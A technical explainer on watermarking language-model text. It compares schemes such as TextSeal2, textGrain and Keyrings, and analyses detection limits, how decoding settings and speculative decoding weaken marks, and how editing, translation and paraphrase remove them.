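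TextSeal's detector makes up for some of the loss by giving more weight to less predictable tokens. It uses a smaller language model to estimate the entropy at each position, and weights the scores from 0.1 for the most predictable token to 1 for the least. In the example with 20 open choices and 80 certain tokens, this would raise the expected score from 1 standard deviation above chance to about 2.2. The detector also searches for watermarked passages within a longer document, which helps when someone has pasted a few generated paragraphs into their own essay.

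TextSeal2 combines two keys into one, and the detector scores every token against the combined key, so it does not have to guess which key produced the token. The software converts each key's number for a word into a value on a bell curve, adds the two values and divides by √2. The result follows the same bell curve and serves as the combined key's number. The software then mixes in fresh random noise, a technique Sander and colleagues took from the AutoMark watermark, and applies Gumbel-max. A strength setting, ρ, controls how much noise is added. Values of 0.64, 0.81 and 0.93 remove about 30%, 50% and 70% of the entropy.

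With two keys, the company can also publish one and keep the other secret, so that outsiders can run a weaker test. At a strength of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test with only the public key detected 27% of 100-token answers and 67% of 200-token answers. The company can still run the stronger test with both keys, which also helps expose anyone who has manipulated the public signal.

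Mistral's Keyrings randomly picks one hidden set of keys, or keyring, for each request and uses it with Gumbel-max throughout the answer. Mistral tested versions with 1, 4, 16 and 64 keyrings. Because the random choice happens once per request, a detector that doesn't know which of 64 keyrings was used loses at most 6 bits of evidence for the whole text, which is little in a long text. With textGrain and TextSeal2, the detector loses some evidence at every token. A detector that tries every keyring has more chances of a false match. To keep its overall false positive rate at 0.1% with 64 keyrings, it has to hold the rate for each one to about 0.0016%.

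The answers also vary less. If the keyring were the only source of variation, ten requests sharing four keyrings would produce at most four different answers. An optional version of Keyrings therefore adds the same kind of noise as TextSeal2.

TextOrca, the detector for Keyrings, weights scores by how probable the tokens were. It reports a conservative p-value, which should never overstate the evidence. TextOrca can also score text marked by TextSeal, and Mistral found that it detected more of that text than TextSeal's own detector did.

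All three companies report that their watermarks do not noticeably harm quality. OpenAI found no practically important loss on benchmarks with its Astra model, and Mistral found no significant difference on quality and agent benchmarks. For TextSeal, Meta also had people compare marked and unmarked answers 6,000 times in five languages and found no perceptible difference. These tests mostly measure the quality of single answers, so they could miss a loss of variety across answers.

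The designs differ more in speed. textGrain must fill in its table after the model computes the probabilities and before the model can start on the next token. This took 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in Meta's version and 0.2 to 0.4 in a minimal one. TextSeal2 stays within 0.9% of ordinary sampling speed when the software prepares the keyed numbers while the model is running.

### How much evidence a token can carry

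Sander and colleagues proved in the TextSeal2 paper that no distortion-free watermark can get more evidence from a token than the entropy the watermark's key removes. Evidence here means the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, averaged over marked text. The ratio compares how probable the token's keyed number is in marked text with how probable it is in unmarked text. One bit of evidence doubles the odds that the text carries the mark.

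A detector can only use the statistical dependence between the key and the chosen token. This dependence is measured by mutual information, which for a distortion-free watermark equals how much knowing the key reduces the token's entropy on average. The detector computes its score from the key and the token, so the score cannot contain information that they lack.

With Gumbel-max, the evidence can be well below the limit. When two tokens are equally likely, the key removes 1 bit of entropy, but the winning number provides only 0.28 bits of evidence. With ten equally likely tokens, the figures are 3.32 and 2.02 bits.

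By this result, a distortion-free watermark cannot be detected if the model's choices remain completely free once the key is fixed. A token that the model was certain to produce cannot carry a mark either. In the weather tool call, only the unit is open, so the call can carry at most 1 bit of the watermark. Even if the key fully determined the unit, unmarked output would match it half of the time, and a better key or detector could not reduce that rate.

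For any detector to catch 90% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, the key must remove at least 5.5 bits of entropy from the text in total. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it must remove at least 8.5 bits. If a text averages 0.5 bits per token and the key removes half of that, a detector needs at least 34 tokens to meet the 0.1% standard. Existing detectors need several times as many.

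The limit does not apply to green lists, since they are not distortion-free. A large enough bonus can force a signal into almost any text, but it does so by making the model write words it otherwise would not have written.

Cryptographers had reached a similar requirement by a different method. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a watermark that can be detected whenever the text contains an unbroken stretch with enough entropy. The paper treats entropy as growing roughly in proportion to length, so a longer text can contain enough entropy even if the model has little choice at each word.

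Newer designs already make nearly the best possible use of the entropy they remove. Sander and colleagues calculated the highest achievable ratio of signal to random variation for 5,169 real next-token distributions from the model Qwen3.5-9B. For a weak mark, TextSeal2's method reached 97% of that maximum on average, so more elaborate optimisation at each token, such as textGrain's, can gain only a few percent.

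How a design removes entropy can still matter in very predictable text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied what happens as a text grows longer while the model becomes more certain of each word. They found that detection in unedited text depends on how often the model departs from its most probable token. Gumbel-max eventually becomes detectable if the number of departures keeps growing with the text, however slowly. textGrain with a fixed number of columns needs that number to grow faster than the square root of the text's length. These results describe ever longer texts, so they don't establish an exact threshold for any particular length.

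Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace this difference to textGrain's limited number of columns, not its entropy budget. They constructed a simple distortion-free watermark with the same entropy loss that remains detectable where textGrain does not. Adding columns helps, but the simple sum of scores then misses some marks that a better test could find.

### Detection rates on unedited text

The figures below are for unedited model output. Editing weakens all of these watermarks. Most of the figures come from Meta's tests of TextSeal2 and competing watermarks on open-weight models. ELI5 is a collection of questions that ask for simple explanations, MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and AIME is a mathematics competition for secondary-school students.

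| Text and test | Length in tokens | False positive rate | Share of marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, OpenAI's test | 200 | 1% | textGrain about 80% |
| Psychology, OpenAI's test | 400 | 1% | textGrain about 95% |
| ELI5 answers, Meta's test | 200 | 0.1% | TextSeal2 91%, SynthID-Text 89%, textGrain 89%, TextSeal 81% |
| ELI5 answers with entropy weighting, Meta's test | 100 | 0.1% | TextSeal2 78%, textGrain 74% |
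| ELI5 answers with entropy weighting, Meta's test | 200 | 0.1% | TextSeal2 97%, textGrain 97% |
| MBPP programs, Meta's test | 256 | 0.1% | TextSeal2 55%, SynthID-Text 50%, textGrain 46%, TextSeal 39% |
| AIME solutions, Meta's test with speculative decoding | 2,048 | 0.1% | TextSeal2 41%, textGrain 38%, others 7–22% |
| ML4 outputs, Mistral's test | 256 | 0.1% | Keyrings 91–95% |

The type of text affects detection more than the choice of watermark does. In Meta's tests, the best and worst of the four designs differed by 10 percentage points on 200-token explanations, but all four did far worse on programs, even though the programs were longer. A 2,048-token mathematical solution was harder to identify than a 100-token explanation. OpenAI saw the same pattern with textGrain. Rijo reports that the company described detection as "substantially lower" where word choice is less flexible, such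 as in mathematics, but gave no percentage in its text.

Text length matters nearly as much. In OpenAI's psychology test, doubling the length from 200 tokens (about 150 words) to 400 cut the share of missed texts from a fifth to a twentieth. A typical email or social media post is shorter than 200 tokens.

Results may also differ by language. Li told 樊 that textGrain's method could work in any language, but that settings tuned on English would need retuning for Chinese because its vocabulary and statistics are different.

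OpenAI's 80% and Meta's 89% for textGrain at 200 tokens are not directly comparable. Meta got a higher figure despite using a stricter false positive rate, but it used a different model, different questions and a temperature of 1, which leaves plenty of choice in sampling. Meta also had to write its own version of textGrain because OpenAI hadn't released the code, and OpenAI's product settings may differ. Meta, for 200-token explanations, and Mistral compared the designs at the same level of variety, measured by how much the answers to one prompt overlap. Otherwise, a design could get a better result just by letting the key determine more of the output.

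Each company's watermark did well in its own comparison. OpenAI said that textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for this. Mistral ranked Keyrings above SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. In Meta's tests without entropy weighting, TextSeal2's detection rate for 100-token answers was 11 percentage points higher than textGrain's on one model, about the same on another, and 5 points lower on a third. So there is good evidence that the newer designs improve on TextSeal, but little evidence about which of them is best.

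Stated false positive rates are also worth checking. The Gamma distribution gives exact p-values in theory, but Sander and colleagues found that no such formula was exact in practice. They scored 10,000 unmarked answers with ten keys and set their thresholds at the level that only one score in a thousand exceeded. Anyone who relies on a detector for a particular kind of document can do the same with unmarked examples of that kind.

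Low detection rates mainly weaken negative results. With TextSeal2's detection rate of 55% for programs and a false positive rate of 0.1%, a positive result still multiplies the odds that a program carries the mark by 550. A negative result divides those odds by only about 2.2, compared with 11 for a 200-token explanation.

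## Testing whether the watermark survives other decoding settings

Companies usually test their watermarks at settings that leave the model plenty of choice, often a temperature of 1. A deployer may run the same model at a lower temperature, force its output into a strict format, or speed up generation with a smaller model that drafts the text. Most of these changes weaken a watermark, and some remove it.

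### Changing the probabilities or replacing the draw

Gumbel-max, Google's tournament and OpenAI's textGrain all add their mark when the software draws a token. Temperature, truncation, penalties, token bans and grammar constraints are applied before the draw and only change its probabilities. The software still uses the secret key to choose among the remaining tokens, so the text carries the mark. The mark is usually weaker, because these settings usually leave less choice between tokens.

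A deployer can also replace the keyed draw with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token without using the key, or with a custom sampler that uses ordinary random numbers. Turning off the watermark for a request has the same effect. In all three cases, the text has no statistical connection to the key for a detector to find.

Changing the probabilities does not break the basic Gumbel-max test, which needs only the key and the text. The false positive rate on human writing also stays the same, because human writing does not depend on the deployer's settings. Only the average score of marked text changes. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, so for a text of 200 tokens the number of standard deviations above chance is

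z ≈ (average score − 1) × √200.

| Text of 200 tokens | Average score | z |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely words at every token | 2.93 | 27 |
| Two equally likely words at every token | 1.50 | 7 |
| Two equally likely words at one token in ten, no choice elsewhere | 1.05 | 0.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.00 | 0 |

A false positive rate of 1% requires a z-score of about 2.3. If a text has a choice at one token in ten, it would have only about a one in twenty chance of reaching that score, and the average such text would need about 2,200 tokens to reach it.

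An auditor can tell whether a setting has weakened the watermark or removed it by combining the scores of many texts, even when the detector fails on nearly every individual text. A single text with a z of 0.7 looks much like one with a z of 0, but a hundred texts with an average z of 0.7 have a combined z of about 7, while a hundred greedy texts stay near 0.

The same arithmetic can be used to calculate how each setting affects the five weather words. Sander and colleagues note in the TextSeal paper that when a token with probability p is chosen, its keyed number behaves like the largest of 1/p random numbers. "Grey", at 25%, behaves like the largest of four, so its average score is the fourth harmonic number, 2.08. Harmonic numbers are also defined for fractions, so the average score over all the words is Σ p·H(1/p). The last column assumes the same choice of words at each of the 200 tokens.

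| Setting | Average score | z over 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.99 | 14.1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.63 | 9.0 |
| Temperature 2 | 2.19 | 16.8 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 1.46 | 6.6 |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | 1.75 | 10.6 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 1.93 | 13.1 |
| "overcast" banned | 1.88 | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.00 | 0 |

Because z grows with the square root of the text's length, halving the temperature here means a detector needs about two and a half times as much text to reach the same z. With top-k sampling at k = 2, it needs four and a half times as much.

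Banning a word can also strengthen the watermark. If one word has a probability of 90% and two others have 5% each, the average score is 1.32. Banning the likely word leaves the other two at 50% each and raises the average to 1.5. For the same reason, repetition penalties can strengthen or weaken the watermark, depending on whether the penalised word was the most likely one.

Green lists are different because they change the scores before the draw. A bonus of 2 for "grey" and "damp" raises the score of "grey" from 2.61 to 4.61, above the 3.31 of "overcast", so even greedy decoding picks the green word. Greedy decoding still picks a word off the green list only where that word leads every green word by more than 2. A tester therefore needs to know which kind of watermark a deployment uses before predicting what a setting will do.

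### Going back and drawing again

Some backtracking filters, such as the Antislop sampler for overused phrases, ban the unwanted token before they draw again.

The new token can still carry the watermark if the software uses the same key. The window before the token has not changed, so the keyed numbers are the same, and Gumbel-max picks the token with the next-highest score after the banned one. If the unwanted phrase is a single token, the result is the same as if that token had been banned from the start, so backtracking loses no more signal than the ban would.

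The redrawn token is weak evidence, however, because it ranked below the token it replaced. With ten equally likely words, the top-ranked word scores 2.93 on average and the second-ranked word scores 1.93. With two equally likely words, the second-ranked word averages only 0.5, which is below the average for unmarked text. A few redraws hardly matter in a text of 200 tokens, but a filter that forces a redraw in every sentence could noticeably lower the total score.

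Backtracking can fail to preserve the mark in several ways:

- The filter may use ordinary random numbers for the new draw, which leaves the new token unmarked.
- The engine may leave repeated windows unmarked, as vLLM does. Going back returns to a used window, so the redraw is unmarked unless the engine also forgets the windows of the discarded tokens.
- The filter may go back without banning anything. Gumbel-max with one key then picks the same token again, and a developer who notices the loop may fix it by turning off the keyed draw.
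- The software may compute later windows from the discarded text, whereas the detector can only compute them from the finished text.

The used-window problem also arose when Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal2 with a draft model. They counted a window as used once the software had tried it, even if the software later discarded the token, so 9% of TextSeal2's tokens got ordinary randomness.

Sander and colleagues did not test token bans or backtracking filters in their TextSeal2 experiments, and neither did Guo and colleagues in their main experiments with repeated sampling. The calculations above show how an ideal implementation would behave. They can't show whether a particular filter handles the key and the windows correctly, so an operator who uses a filter has to measure its effect on the watermark.

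### Temperature, truncation and penalties

Lower temperatures weaken sampling watermarks. In *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026), lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.2 reduced detection in 100-token texts from 99% to 38% on the model OPT-1.3B and from 98% to 37% on Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B.

The study treats a test that misses 95% of watermarked text as useless, which implies a false positive rate of 5%. Both models are small and lack the assistant tuning that narrows word choice, so the temperature at which an assistant's text loses its watermark could be higher than for these models.

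Newer watermarks on current models show the same effect. The table gives detection rates from Sander and colleagues for 200-token explanations at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The figures for a temperature of 1 are ranges across three models.

| Watermark | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| TextSeal2 | 56% | 71–91% |
| textGrain, Meta's version | 55% | 71–91% |
| TextSeal | 37% | 53–82% |

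TextSeal2's detection rate was only 22% at 100 tokens and a temperature of 0.7. That temperature is an ordinary choice for a chat product, so a rate measured at a temperature of 1 can greatly overstate detection on real output. The ranges also show that switching models can affect the detection rate as much as changing the temperature.

Low temperatures also make text more repetitive. In *Predictive Likelihood Ratios*, the share of distinct items among the 100 keyed values fell from about 80% at a temperature of 0.5 to about 70% at 0.2. A well-designed detector counts a repeated item only once, so repetition leaves it with less evidence.

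Repetition can mislead testers too. The same study tried a statistic that measures only repetition, without using the key. On an existing benchmark, where the marked and unmarked texts were generated at different temperatures, it missed at most 1.2% of the marked texts. When both sets were generated at a temperature of 0.1, it missed 93–95%. A tester who compares marked text at one temperature with unmarked text at another may be detecting the temperature difference rather than the watermark.

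*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) examines tests that compare the whole distribution of scores with the one expected by chance, instead of just adding up the scores. At low temperatures, repeated phrases produce clusters of identical scores, which make the distribution differ more from chance and can help such tests detect the watermark. But repetitive unmarked text would also produce clusters if the detector counted every repeat, so the threshold has to be set using unmarked text that is just as repetitive.

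There is less evidence on truncation. Sander and colleagues kept top-p at 0.95 in their main TextSeal2 tests, and Guo and colleagues used neither top-p nor top-k, so neither group isolated the effect of truncation on a sampling watermark. Neither group varied repetition penalties in its main experiments. The weather table shows the likely direction of truncation's effect, but the size of the effect depends on how often the model's next-word probabilities have a long tail to cut off.

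A weight watermark depends less on decoding settings. *MarkTune* (2025) reports detection rates of 94–98% at a false positive rate of 1% for Qwen3-4B-Base, across three temperatures from 0.5 to 1, one top-p setting and one top-k setting.

### Beam search

Gumbel-max cannot mark the output of beam search that ranks partial texts by probability alone, because there is no random draw for it to control. A green list can still work because its bonus raises the ranking of texts with many green words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their green list with beam search and found that the mark remained strong.

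vLLM sets the temperature of beam search requests to 0 by default, so having the watermark switched on is not proof of a mark. An operator who uses beam search should run the detector on the output.

### Structured output, code and mathematics

A grammar constraint bans a long list of tokens, and the list changes at every step. A free-text field can still carry as much of the watermark as ordinary prose.

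Guo and colleagues tested answers in a plain format and in JSON with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer. Using vLLM's fixed-key watermark and a false positive rate of 1%, they found a higher detection rate for JSON in six of eleven comparisons and a lower one in five. On school mathematics problems, the rate rose from 31% to 52% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 67% to 47% for Qwen2.5-14B. The format can also change the length of a model's explanations, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a grammar. They do show that JSON with a reasoning field can carry a watermark, though a tool call with two short values has far less room for one.

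Allowing more tokens helps little with short programs. In Sander and colleagues' test on Python problems with Qwen3.5-9B, TextSeal2's detection rate rose only from 47% at 128 tokens to 60% at 512, because most programs ended early. The false positive rate was 1%, ten times the rate for the explanations, so a positive result at 512 tokens raises the odds that a program carries the mark about 60-fold.

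Mathematical solutions are longer, which partly makes up for their low entropy. On competition problems, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, TextSeal2's detection rate rose from 4% after 256 tokens to 11% after 512, 24% after 1,024 and 41% after 2,048. A short answer copied from a long solution would therefore almost never test positive.

*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) proposes marking whole outputs instead of single tokens. A sentence may have several good translations even though each word is nearly certain once the first few are in place. The paper's method, SeqMark, divides the likely outputs into valid and invalid groups, each containing good outputs, and marks the text by choosing a valid one. SeqMark raised the F1 score by up to 28% on translation, summaries and code. F1 combines the detection rate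 with the share of flagged texts that carry the mark, so this result can't be converted directly into a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

### Speculative decoding

Drafting with a small model doesn't change the probabilities of the final text, but it changes how the software chooses each token.

Suppose the small model gives three words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, while the large model gives them 20%, 40% and 40%. If the small model drafts the first word, the software accepts it with a probability of 20/60, or one third. If the software rejects the word, it draws a replacement from the words to which the small model gave lower probabilities than the large model did. The small model's probability is 10 points lower for the second word and 30 points lower for the third, so they are drawn with probabilities of 25% and 75%. The final words follow the large model's probabilities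 exactly.

The replacement is difficult to mark because the software has already used the keyed numbers to choose the draft word, and that result also gives some information about the words that lost. If the software reused those numbers, it would pick the third word 86% of the time instead of 75%, and the watermark would no longer be distortion-free. Many designs therefore use a second key for replacements, which dilutes the signal just as TextSeal's random choice between two keys does.

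Sander and colleagues measured the penalty with Qwen3.5-0.8B drafting eight tokens at a time for Qwen3.5-9B. Each answer had 200 tokens, and the false positive rate was 0.1%.

| Watermark | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |
| textGrain, OpenAI's method for drafts | 89% | 84% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain, second key for replacements | 89% | 67% |
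| AutoMark | 91% | 60% |
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |

Each round of drafting and checking produced 2.74 tokens on average, so the last tokens of the rounds made up about 37% of the text. Most of these last tokens were replacements for drafted tokens. In AutoMark's output, they scored 0.84 under the key for the drafts, below the average of 1 for unmarked text, because drafting had selected a different token in each position. They therefore cancelled some of the evidence from the other tokens.

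TextSeal2 avoids this by using only the part of the keyed numbers that hasn't been used yet. In the light-bulb picture of Gumbel-max, a bulb that is still burning has the same expected remaining life as a new one. The software subtracts the elapsed time and uses what remains as fresh random numbers to choose the replacement. The last tokens then scored 1.34 on average, close to the 1.42 of accepted drafts, and the number of tokens per round did not change.

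OpenAI's method checks drafts against probabilities that already include the watermark. This kept most of textGrain's signal but reduced tokens per round by 5%. The textGrain and SynthID-Text figures come from Meta's setup and aren't measurements of ChatGPT or Gemini.

*Improve the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Hu and Huang that no scheme can have both the highest acceptance rate and the strongest watermark. The proof treats a watermark as either fully preserved or not. The 2026 paper measures strength on a continuous scale and tries to avoid this conflict by making the decision to accept a draft depend on the key as well.

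The original TextSeal looked better in Sander and colleagues' first tests, which used 400-token answers, a temperature of 0.8 and extra prediction layers instead of a separate draft model. The large models accepted 29–46% of drafts with or without the watermark. Detection weakened slightly but stayed well above the 1% threshold. The later test used half as much text and a stricter threshold, which made the weaker detection much easier to see.

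Mistral also designed Keyrings to work with speculative decoding and compared it with other watermarks in that mode. Its summary does not give separate detection rates for ordinary and speculative decoding, so a deployer who uses speculative decoding should ask for the rate in that mode.

### Several answers to the same prompt

When a deployer samples several answers to the same prompt and takes a vote, a watermark with a fixed key can spoil the vote by making the answers agree. The usual remedies can weaken the watermark.

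Guo and colleagues traced the problem to fixed phrases. Ten responses may reason differently but all introduce their answer with "The answer is". vLLM computes its keyed numbers from the last four tokens, so once such a phrase takes up all four, every response gets the same numbers for the answer. Adding a random note to each prompt helped only partly, as all ten short trivia answers were still identical for 81% of the questions, more than twice the share without a watermark.

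Two keys don't fully solve the problem either. If two answers are equally likely, two unmarked responses agree half of the time, while two responses watermarked with the same key and window always agree. With an even choice between two keys, watermarked responses agree 75% of the time, because they use the same key in half of the cases and agree by chance in half of the rest. By default, vLLM's two-key mode uses the second key for only 10% of tokens, which raises the figure to 91%.

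Some methods make the responses to one request fully independent. Guo and colleagues compared these methods on school mathematics problems in JSON, using Qwen2.5-7B and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Method | Responses independent? | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed key | No | 51.6% |
| A different key for each of ten responses | Yes | 33.1% |
| One key, used once per four-token window across all responses | Yes | 28.6% |
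| SOLO | Yes | 37.1% |

Testing ten keys raises the threshold for each key from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations. Using each window only once avoids this increase, but the responses share so many phrases that only 53% of the tokens are watermarked.

SOLO, Guo and colleagues' own method, also uses each window only once but makes shared windows rarer. Its window is the last two tokens plus two earlier "anchors". A hash function gives every token a number, and the anchors are the token with the lowest number among those 3 to 12 places back and the one with the lowest number among those 13 to 32 places back. Two responses that both contain "The answer is" usually have different anchors, so both can carry the mark. SOLO raised the share of marked tokens to 68%.

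SOLO had a significantly higher detection rate than separate keys in 21 of 26 combinations of model, task and format. But its rates ranged from 9% to 82%, so independence does not guarantee that a detector will recognise a particular answer. Independence is also guaranteed only among the responses to one request. An application that sends the same prompt in ten separate requests uses the same key each time and can still get matching answers.

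Picking the best of several responses should usually leave the watermark in place, because every candidate carries it and selection doesn't use the key. However, a selector that prefers the most predictable wording would tend to choose candidates with a weaker mark. Guo and colleagues measured how often at least one of ten answers was correct, which limits the accuracy any selector can achieve. A fixed key lowered that share by up to 21.9 percentage points, while SOLO changed it by at most 1.1. The study did not measure detection on the selected answer.

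### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in almost any order. The tokens before a blank may not exist yet when the model fills it, so watermarks that use a window of preceding tokens need changes.

Detection also depends on temperature. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that its mark can't be applied at a temperature of 0, where the model makes no random choices. With *TIDEmark* (2026), another watermark for diffusion language models, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.6 increased the detection rate for code from 9.6% to 39.4%. On the model LLaDA2.1, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the rate for news summaries from 29.5% to 78%.

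*dgMARK* (Hong and No, 2026) instead puts the mark in the order in which positions are filled. A keyed function assigns every token a 0 or a 1, and the software first fills the positions where the model's proposed token matches a pattern of alternating 0s and 1s. Each filled position changes the model's proposals for the others, so the finished text matches the pattern more often than the 50% expected by chance. The method can work even when the model always proposes its most probable token. A deployer who changes the filling order would remove the mark, just as replacing the random draw removes the Gumbel-max mark.

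### A test protocol

A deployer can run the following test with the watermark's detector. An outside auditor can run it by giving the key holder a shuffled mix of marked and unmarked texts and keeping the labels secret.

1. Record the model and engine versions, the watermark settings, and everything that affects the decoding loop, including draft models, output formats, bans and filters. Confirm that each request in the test really has the watermark on.
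2. Collect prompts from the product's real use and sort them by task. Generate marked and unmarked answers to them with identical decoding settings, so that differences in temperature or repetition can't pass for a watermark.
3. Set the threshold with unmarked text, and check it on human writing of the same kind. At a false positive rate of 1%, 1,000 texts put only about ten above the threshold, so several thousand are better. Scoring each text with several unused keys gives more data.
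4. Report the detection rate for each task and length, along with the false positive rate and the margin of error. With 200 marked texts and a detection rate near 50%, the margin is about 7 percentage points either way.
5. Change one setting at a time within the range the product allows, then test the combinations it actually uses. Include bans, penalties and backtracking filters, for which published figures are scarce.
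6. If detection fails, add up the scores of all the marked texts, counting each repeated window and token only once. A combined score well above chance means that the setting has weakened the mark. A combined score near chance in a large sample suggests that something has replaced the keyed draw or that the detector has the wrong key.
7. Send the same prompt many times, both within one request and in separate requests. Compare the variety of the answers and the accuracy of any vote with the watermark on and off.
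8. Repeat the test after every change to the model, the engine or the filters.

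## Testing whether the watermark survives editing and rewriting

A watermark that survives every decoding setting can still disappear after the text is generated. Anyone who receives the text can ask a second model to reword or translate it, and if that model's decoding loop adds no watermark, unmarked words replace the marked ones. A deployer might even do this unintentionally, by buying answers from a watermarked API and having a small open-weight model shorten them before customers see them.

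If the model that rewrites a text has its own watermark, the new version carries that mark instead. An answer that ChatGPT wrote and Claude translated could therefore test positive for a Claude watermark and negative for an OpenAI one.

### Why one changed word spoils several scores

A token's keyed number depends partly on the window of tokens before it, which was three tokens long in the TextSeal tests by Sander and colleagues. If an editor replaces a one-token word in the middle of a marked sentence, the detector gets unrelated numbers for the new word and for the next three tokens, whose windows include it. Those four scores drop to the average for unmarked text. With vLLM's four-token window, five scores drop.

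If someone changes a fraction f of the tokens, chosen at random, a token's score survives only if that token and all k tokens in its window are unchanged, which has probability (1 − f)^(k+1).

| Tokens changed | Scores left, window of 1 | Scores left, window of 3 | Scores left, window of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 66% | 59% |
| 25% | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 3% |

Edits close together damage the watermark less than scattered edits, because their effects overlap. Rewriting one paragraph in ten leaves the watermark in the other nine almost intact.

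A shorter window would help, but short windows repeat more often, and repeated windows cause loops and matching answers. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) used no window. Their software generates text from a long sequence of keyed random numbers, and the detector searches for the best alignment between the text and the sequence. Replacing a word then mostly lowers only that word's score. However, the watermark preserves the model's probabilities only up to a maximum amount of generated text.

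### Synonyms, rewording and translation

OpenAI tested textGrain on edited passages of 400 tokens. According to 樊, the detector found the watermark in 92% of unedited passages, in 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and in 17% after they replaced 25%. Rijo reports that the target false positive rate for OpenAI's figures was 1%.

These rates are consistent with scoring by windows, where replacing one word can spoil several scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a detection rate of 92% means that the average marked passage scores about 3.7 standard deviations above chance, against a threshold of 2.3. The two lower rates correspond to averages of about 2.7 and 1.4, so the lighter edit removed roughly a quarter of the signal and the heavier one nearly two thirds. If each new word had spoiled only its own score, the detector would still have caught about 85% and 68% of the passages.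 The actual losses are what we would expect if each replacement spoiled three scores or slightly more.

Longer texts can make up for this, but after the heavier edit, a passage would need to be about seven times as long, or close to 3,000 tokens, for detection to return to 92%.

Rewording a whole text damages the watermark more than swapping individual words does. If each token's score depends on the three tokens before it, a run of ten unchanged tokens leaves seven usable scores, and a run of three leaves none. The runs that survive are often names, quotations and stock phrases, where the model had few likely tokens to choose from. Translation leaves hardly any unchanged runs. Rijo writes that textGrain's pattern mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text.

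Other token-level watermarks have the same weakness. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* found that detection accuracy for SynthID-Text (2025) dropped sharply even after light paraphrasing or translation. In 2024 OpenAI said an earlier watermark of its own was effective against local changes but less robust to translation or rewording by another model, as quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been created by AI*.

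Tying the watermark to meaning as well as exact words may help it survive paraphrasing, which should preserve meaning. The SynthID study proposes such a hybrid, called SynGuard. Sander and colleagues agree that semantic watermarks are more robust, but left them out of their TextSeal comparison because the extra model needed to represent meaning makes them harder to deploy.

The effect of editing also depends on the kind of text, because a watermark that is weak before editing is easier to remove. *EntroBench*, by Qin, Tu and colleagues, compared eight watermarks on seven tasks at three levels of entropy and found that current methods struggle to perform consistently across those levels. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of edits separately for long explanations, short replies and code.

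### Marked passages in human documents

People also paste generated paragraphs into their own writing. The marked tokens stay intact, but the human text around them adds random variation to the total score. If 400 marked tokens sit in a document of 4,000, the excess score is the same as for the 400 tokens alone, but the standard deviation is about 3.2 (√10) times as large.

Sander and colleagues inserted 400-token watermarked answers into Wikipedia text. Testing the whole document no longer gave a p-value as low as 0.01 once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. TextSeal's local search still gave a p-value below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, when only 3.3% of the document was watermarked.

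The search scores overlapping stretches of text, starting at 50 tokens and doubling in length. A 12,000-token document has about 960 of them. Some stretch will score high by chance, so the detector multiplies the lowest p-value by the number of stretches tried. Watermarked text in a single block can still be detected after this correction, but scattered fragments may be missed. When Sander and colleagues split 400 watermarked tokens into three fragments within an 8,000-token document, the search found them. It performed worse with five fragments of about 80 tokens each.

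Those passages were unedited, and the team chose a temperature of 1 to strengthen the signal. Paragraphs that a writer generated at a lower temperature and then edited to fit into an essay would be harder to detect.

### Whether any watermark can resist removal

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether a better design could solve the problem for good. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without making the text significantly worse. They proved that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions:

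- The attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a practical number of such changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

Repeatedly making random changes that preserve a text's quality amounts to a random walk through the set of good answers. After enough steps, the text depends on the original hardly at all. It is close to a random good answer and has no connection to the watermark key. A detector with a low false positive rate must leave nearly all such answers unflagged, so it will almost certainly miss this one too. The argument applies however the watermark works, and the attacker doesn't need the key.

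Zhang and colleagues also built the attack and used it to remove three existing watermarks for language models, including the green list, with only a minor loss of quality.

Critics can reply that the assumptions are hard to meet. Every step needs a quality check, and if the judge is imperfect, small errors can add up over many steps. The proof also guarantees only a good answer to the prompt, which may differ from the original. Someone who must preserve every claim in a legal brief has far fewer acceptable texts to move through than someone who needs any decent essay on the subject.

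The random walk has these drawbacks, but Zhang and colleagues expect the theorem's assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. The drawbacks hardly matter for today's token-level watermarks, because ordinary rewording removes most of the signal without a random walk. The theorem matters more for future designs, including semantic watermarks that might survive a single paraphrase.

Another reply is that the theorem is correct but a watermark doesn't have to be strong to be useful. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* says that watermarks can realistically be made harder to evade, so that most AI-generated content remains identifiable, but expects them to be of limited use in high-stakes settings. Li, textGrain's lead author, told 樊 that textGrain mainly deters people from copying and pasting AI text unchanged. Li also argued for limiting access to the detector, because otherwise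 people could keep revising a text until the detector missed it.

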